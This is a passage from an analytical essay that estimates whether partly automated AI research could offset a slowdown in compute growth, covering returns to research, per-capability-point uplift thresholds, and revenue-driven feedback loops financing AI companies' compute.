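| 2 years | 81× | 5.8× | 13× | 95× |
| 3 years | 729× | 12× | 30× | 243× |

The 10-fold jump initially doubles the speed of progress, which is just enough to make up for slower compute growth, but progress immediately starts to fall behind. Even a 900-fold jump, the size Davidson and Houlden assume for full automation, offsets the slowdown for only about two years.

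The table leaves out the possibility that better algorithms also produce better AI researchers or let the company run more of them. Labour could then keep growing quickly after the jump. If this effect is strong enough, the speedup sustains itself.

### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson of Forethought explain the condition with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress then slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

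If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1 month and so on. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the process before that.

The returns to research, r, are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, on either side of the threshold of 1.

Progress that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet efficiency grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. Extending their example gives roughly 180-fold growth after two years. With no new hardware, efficiency would have to grow 13.5-fold a year, or 182-fold over two years, to keep the old pace in the first illustration. Automated research could therefore replace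 all hardware growth for about two years without becoming self-sustaining, provided that it started that fast.

Outside computing, r is usually low. Erdil and colleagues report that US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 0.27. If more research does raise productivity, ideas have become much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have also needed more and more research to grow steadily.

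Software has done better. Most of the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI. The estimate for algorithms in general comes from Eth and Davidson.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
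| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even the field that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant of these could be on either side of the threshold. The highest estimate, 4, is also the roughest. It is the 28% annual efficiency gain of the typical algorithm for large datasets divided by the annual growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

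The chess estimate averages over a jump in efficiency in 2020, when Stockfish, a leading chess program, began using neural networks. Such an average predicts future progress well only if similar discoveries keep coming.

Eth and Davidson raise these figures because most of them leave out faster inference, improvements made after training and entirely new capabilities. Their best guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because growth in compute may have produced some of the past progress. They also expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the hardware's physical limits.

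### Correcting for compute

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examine how much compute contributes to progress. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, they also found central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But that number does not directly measure the people or chips used to produce the papers.

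They therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, when its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With a weight of two-thirds for compute, research effort grew almost 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, so r was about 0.95.

Once AI does the research using a fixed stock of chips, labour's weight of one-third cuts this to about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

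This correction assumes that a useful experiment always needs the same amount of compute. The last column of the table drops that assumption and shows the factor by which each doubling of efficiency must multiply the number of useful experiments before progress speeds up by itself. It uses Ho and Whitfill's figures for staff, compute and the weight given to each.

| Past yearly growth in efficiency | r | r after the correction | Increase in experiments needed per doubling of efficiency |
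|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.1× |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.52 | 1.4× |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.2× |

If algorithmic efficiency has grown 3-fold a year, progress does not accelerate even when every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of experiments that can be run. If it has grown 10-fold a year, a much smaller increase in experiments is enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought's disagreement with Ho and Whitfill therefore depends as much on how fast algorithms have improved as on how much compute experiments need.

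Ho and Whitfill also give a reason why their estimates of r may be too low. AI companies use ideas from outside research. For example, residual connections, a way of passing information through a network, came from work on images. Outside research has probably grown more slowly than research inside the companies, so counting both would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

### A threshold in capability points

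Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct route in their September 2026 paper by asking how much more research a company gets from a more capable model. They multiply three effects, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{returns to research}\times\text{effect of capability on research effort}\times\text{effect of efficiency on capability}>1.$$

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, which is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. They assume that an increase in efficiency has the same effect as an equal proportional increase in training compute. They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency, staff and chips all roughly tripled each year.

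If one additional point of capability raises research effort by 15%, then with returns of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually ends up 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. That adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point of capability, which can produce another in the same way. If a point raises effort by less than 15%, each further gain is smaller than the last and the process dies out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 increased its research effort by 15%.

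If efficiency had been growing 10-fold a year and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%. But effective compute would then have grown 45-fold a year, which would have added 25 points a year at 15 points per factor of ten. The best models gained only about 17 points a year between June 2024 and August 2025. That gain matches about 10 points per factor of ten, which would put the threshold at about 11%.

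### From a fourfold uplift to 9%

To estimate the actual effect of one point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff survey of March 2026 gave a fourfold uplift. If the whole increase came evenly over those 16 points, each point multiplied output by

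$$4^{1/16}\approx 1.09,$$

or 9% per point. The gains compound, so 16 increases of 9% come to a factor of about 4.

This figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55-fold uplift would give only 3% per point. The survey also asked about people's output, but research effort includes experiments too. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, which gives about 4% per point. With both corrections, the figure is little more than 1% per point.

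Another method in the paper also points to a low figure. It treats AI's contribution as a number of AI workers, adjusted for how capable they are. Data from 2023 on the trade-off between training and inference suggest that gaining one ECI point is equivalent to adding 15% to 30% more AI workers. If a company divides its budget well, a 1% increase in AI workers raises research effort by 1% times the AI workers' share of R&D spending. With a share of 5%, roughly the earlier guess for OpenAI, one point adds about 1% to research effort. The share would have to be at least half for a point to add 15%.

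However, that calculation may understate AI's value. OpenAI has moved research compute to coding inference so quickly that it may have been far from the best split of its budget. The data also predate today's coding agents.

The 9% is an average, so it could be too low for the newest models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 10 of the 16 points raised output 1.5-fold and the last 6 raised it from 1.5-fold to 4-fold. Each of the first 10 points would then have added 4%, and each of the last 6 would have added 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

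### What later measurements change

The reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 4 in March to 12 in October. If each point adds 15%, a tripling takes about eight points. Anthropic's models probably gained more than that. If they used to gain 17 points a year, like the best models overall, and then improved 1.9 times as fast, they gained about 19 points in those seven months. A tripling over 19 points is about 6% per point. This is only a rough figure because the two polls asked different questions in different ways, but it shows how the reported uplift can rise sharply even if the effect of each point doesn't grow.

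METR's finding gives a similar result. Cotra inferred a tenfold labour uplift from it, which would raise research effort 3.2-fold if labour and experiments have equal weight. The models gained about 32 points over the year, so the increase works out to about 4% per point, compounded.

METR's randomized trial of Fable 5 against Claude Opus 4.6 is the most direct measurement of this effect. It found a 1.8-fold speedup, which works out to 15% per point if the models are about four points apart. The best models used to improve by that much in three months. But the task suits AI well, so the trial probably overstates the effect on research as a whole.

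AI could also keep progress at twice the old pace without crossing the 15% threshold, but only while staff and chips kept growing as before. At that pace, the models would gain about 34 points a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold. Growth in staff and chips would increase research effort 3-fold, so AI would have to increase it a further 13.5-fold, which is 8% per point, compounded over 34 points.

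*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. It compares how much an improvement in AI adds to later research with how much harder it makes further improvement. More people or chips speed up progress without necessarily changing this ratio. A company can also cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up, because the additional gains are small at first.

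Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of reasoning models. These models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models probably explain less of the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR's comparison period ran until October 2025 and already included many of them.

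### A lower bar for offsetting a slowdown

The 15% threshold applies to a company with no growth in staff or chips. In a compute slowdown, both would probably still grow, so AI would only have to supply the rest of the growth in research effort. In the first illustration, effort has to grow 9-fold a year. If staff double each year and experiment compute grows 1.5-fold, together they raise effort by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and AI has to raise it another 5.2-fold. At the old pace, the models gain 17 points a year, so AI has to raise effort by about 10% per point.

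The table gives the same calculation for other rates of hardware growth. Staff double every year in all but the last row.

| Yearly hardware growth after the slowdown | Effect needed per point if efficiency had grown 3-fold a year | Effect needed per point if it had grown 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5% | 3% |
| 2-fold | 7% | 5% |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 6% |
| None | 13% | 9% |
| None, and no growth in staff | 15% | 11% |

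Most of the estimates above are between 1% and 6%, while Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 9%. An effect of 4% to 6% would fully or nearly offset a fall in hardware growth from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. A fall to 1.5-fold would probably slow progress unless, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, models become more useful to researchers with each point.

These requirements assume that labour can keep replacing experiments at the same rate. If it cannot, each point adds less as AI labour becomes more plentiful. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the extra chips a company could buy with the revenue from better models.

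### How long an acceleration could last

A company that crossed the threshold could fall below it again. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose two parts each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 99%. Total compute falls to 50.5% of its original level, so efficiency nearly doubles. Further improvements to the improved part then save almost no compute, and progress stalls until AI or people improve the other part.

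Burtsev makes the same point about a whole approach to AI. As researchers near the limit of what an approach can achieve, AI can't speed up their work enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress, and the acceleration ends. A new approach might raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

The time it takes to develop a new model limits the acceleration too. In Burtsev's model, the fastest rate at which an additional gain can grow is

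$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau},$$

where 𝓡 is his ratio and τ is the time before an improvement comes back as a more capable research model. If 𝓡 is 1.5 and τ is six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double, however productive the researchers are. Automated research could thus be self-sustaining and still take years to outgrow a large shortfall in hardware.

Faster progress in algorithms also does not guarantee faster progress in everything else. AI might become very good at problems where it can check its own score, including many in AI research, without improving as quickly at less clearly defined work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, automation would make up for slower growth in computing power in mathematics and programming, but not in skills that depend on scarce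 data.

Estimates for a single company leave out what companies learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to an average of 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at its competitor. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but each improvement would lead to 1.1 more across the two, so their combined progress would speed up. It is unknown how much AI companies learn from one another's improvements, and they try to limit it, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's report.

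## Whether partial automation keeps investment in compute growing

Forecasting models such as Kwa's take the growth of compute as given, but AI that does part of the research could change that growth. If AI makes the next AI models more useful, customers and investors will pay for more chips and the slowdown will come later. If those models disappoint, money may run short sooner, which would also delay automation.

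A link between early automation and a late slowdown in computing power changes the odds that automation comes first. Suppose, with invented dates, that the slowdown is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2031, and full automation in 2029 or 2033. If the dates are independent, automation comes first in a quarter of cases. If early automation always goes together with a late slowdown, it comes first in half of them.

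### From better models to more chips

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute helps produce better models. Partial automation can speed up this loop by helping researchers improve models faster.

Revenue has so far grown more than fast enough to keep up with spending on computing power. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. If chips' performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grows 1.9-fold. To match that growth in spending, the two companies' revenue would still have to reach about $1.4 trillion a year by August 2030.

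You and Bye think the outlook depends partly on whether revenue grows because models improve or because more people adopt them. Adoption slows after a few years. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT and then only threefold in 2024, and the boom in coding agents could slow in the same way. To prevent that, new models would have to do work that customers could not buy before, such as large projects or office work outside programming. Partly automated research may not produce such models, because many of the improvements agents have found so far make training cheaper without giving the model new abilities.

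### Chips for automated researchers

Developers also have a reason to buy chips that does not depend on customers. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers make additional compute more useful. If labour and experiments have equal weight, ten times the labour makes each additional experiment about 3.2 times as valuable for research. With the lower elasticity of 0.71, the factor is about 3.5. A shortage of experiment compute would therefore limit automated research but also make developers willing to pay more for chips.

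In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects the price of compute to approach the value of what one more AI worker produces. In spring 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour, and he estimated that it could run about ten workers at GPT-5's level. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so the price could rise a great deal. Compute had usually become about 30% cheaper each year, but its price had just risen 30% in four months. Todd could not tell whether this was the start of a trend or a brief effect of coding agents. Higher prices encourage companies to build data centres, but until those open, a developer with a fixed budget gets 23% less compute than before the rise.

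Competition strengthens the motive to buy chips for research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan in its filing to go public, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this may buy chips for research even if it could earn more by serving customers. It still needs investors to pay for the chips, because research brings in no money until someone buys the resulting model.

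### How software, hardware and the economy reinforce one another

AI can also help to design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of effect as a technological feedback loop, in which research or automation in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. In the model, growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

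A simplified case with two sectors illustrates how this works. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate at which researchers add to it by 0.7%, and the corresponding figure for chips is 0.5%. Progress in either sector alone would gradually slow. If each sector also helps the other, progress accelerates when the product of the two cross-effects is greater than

$$(1-0.7)\times(1-0.5)=0.15.$$

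If a 1% improvement in each sector speeds up additions to the other by 0.4%, that is enough, since 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. Output becomes infinite within six years. Ord's analysis of delays is a reason not to take the infinity literally. The simulation still suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a lot, but it starts with software research already automated. It is therefore better evidence that full automation could end a compute slowdown than that partial automation could postpone one.

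Cunningham and colleagues apply the same approach to the whole economy or to a single company that spends its revenue on chips. If one measures capability by effective compute and leaves out data and inference, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$s+y\,(1+rw)>1.$$

Here *s* is the strength of the software loop as a fraction of the strength it would need to sustain itself, and *y* is the percentage by which chip purchases rise when effective compute rises 1%. As before, *r* is the returns to research, and *w* is the weight of experiments in research effort. The 1 in brackets represents the chips used for training, and *rw* represents those used for experiments.

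Suppose *r* is 1 and *w* is one half. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year. If 13.5-fold growth in effective compute caused all of that growth, and chip purchases rose in proportion to revenue, *y* would be ln 3/ln 13.5, or about 0.42. The software loop would then need only 37% of the strength it needs alone, so AI would have to raise research effort by about 5.5% per ECI point instead of 15%. If half of the revenue growth (in logarithms) came from wider adoption of existing abilities, AI would have to raise research effort by about 10% per point.

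Most estimates of AI's actual effect are between 1% and 6% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 9%. A loop that is too weak on its own could therefore become self-sustaining with revenue, but the estimates don't settle whether it does. The condition also leaves out how long each round takes, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

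### What pays for compute now

Much of the money for compute still comes from investors who expect future returns. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in May 2026, while its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Its public offering in November raised another $81 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

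But Anthropic's revenue has caught up with its compute bill. The table combines Tully's figures for 2026 with earlier ones from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

| Period | Revenue, per year | Compute cost as a share of revenue | Compute cost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | 1,056% | $0.4 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% | $7.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualized | $46 billion | 48% | $22 billion |

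Anthropic is good evidence that revenue from better models can pay for more compute, but its revenue growth has slowed. Revenue grew 2.4-fold in the second quarter and 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Growth of 45% a quarter is still 4.4-fold a year. However, Anthropic had reportedly reached an annualized $65 billion by the end of July, and the third-quarter figure annualizes to only $67 billion, so most of the increase probably came before August. Mowshowitz thinks growth has likely picked up again since.

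OpenAI shows how the loop can weaken. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan. Between the second and third quarters, it had grown by 50%. People inside the company told reporters that customers had not increased their spending, and the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even though it had already lowered its target.

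Two flat months are too few to show that demand for AI has stopped growing, and some customers may have gone to competitors. OpenAI also has time to recover. It has $130 billion in cash and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, a rate at which the cash would last almost three years. If that rate doubled and OpenAI raised no new money, the cash would last about 17 months, until roughly May 2028.

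Investors can lose confidence much faster than a company runs out of cash. On the day the news about OpenAI's revenue came out, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. A Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also unsettled investors, so the revenue news explains only part of the fall.

### What must pay for it later

Anthropic has promised to buy far more compute than it uses now. Tully puts its contracts at $630 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the total, or $441 billion. Huxiu reports that the commitments run for eight to ten years, so $630 billion would average $63 billion to $79 billion a year, about three times the second-quarter rate. Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue would just about cover that. If revenue disappoints, the contracts will still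 keep chips coming for a while, but Anthropic would have less money for new contracts, so the slowdown could come later and be sharper.

Each additional year of growth in computing power costs the industry as a whole more than the last. JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending of $1.4 trillion in 2027. To keep computing power growing 2.5-fold for one more year, companies would have to spend about $2.7 trillion in 2028. If the equipment lasts five years, the 2028 purchases must bring in at least $540 billion a year to recover their cost, before paying for electricity and staff or making any profit. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year.

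Revenue could reach the necessary level if it keeps tripling, so investors might reasonably pay in advance. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that Epoch AI's GATE model, a simulation of how automation affects the economy, supports much larger investments in AI. But that case depends on large gains in output, which few companies have seen. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If the executives are right, AI companies can keep growing for a time by taking a larger share of existing spending, but the economy will not grow fast enough to pay for many more doublings.

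### Whether better efficiency reduces demand for chips

When algorithms improve, the same chips can do more work. If customers wanted a fixed amount of AI work, demand for chips would fall. But cheaper AI also leads people to use more of it. If prices fall in line with costs, demand for chips changes in proportion to

$$A^{\eta-1},$$

where A is the efficiency of running models and η is the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls 1%. If η is 1.5, doubling efficiency raises demand for chips by 41%. If η is 0.5, it reduces demand by 29%.

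Demand has so far grown faster than efficiency. Between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell 22-fold, yet its compute spending rose about 50-fold. Part of that rise came from research and from customers it won from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about the whole market. The increase in compute prices in early 2026 is better evidence, because prices would have fallen if efficiency had grown faster than demand across the market.

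Investment in compute could stop growing if models get cheaper faster than people find new uses for them. Customers who keep their spending flat, as OpenAI's did in the autumn, may be getting all the AI work they want. In research, better efficiency should keep making chips more valuable as long as there are more experiments worth running.

### Limits on the loop

A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one paid for with 2027 revenue would open in 2031 or 2032. Strong revenue can postpone a slowdown caused by a lack of investment, but it would come too late to prevent a shortage of factories around 2030 and would mostly raise the price of the available chips. Data centres take only one to two years to build, so higher revenue can expand them sooner.

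AI companies may also fail to capture enough of the value they create. Todd thinks fierce competition from open models keeps prices below what AI is worth to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that estimated consumers' gains from chatbots to be well above the companies' revenue. Competition has since grown, as Google and Amazon released well-received new models in late 2026. If automated research helps every developer improve at a similar pace, customers could get much better AI while no developer earns enough to keep multiplying its compute.

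Rapid progress may provoke resistance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also note that the Trump administration largely left AI companies alone until Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. They expect even minor obstacles to releasing models to slow the growth of revenue, and therefore of compute. For example, if new models triple revenue every year and regulators delay each release by three months, revenue at any given time will be about a quarter lower than without the delays. Developers could still use unreleased models for their own research, so such delays would slow the growth of compute more than they would slow the automation of research.
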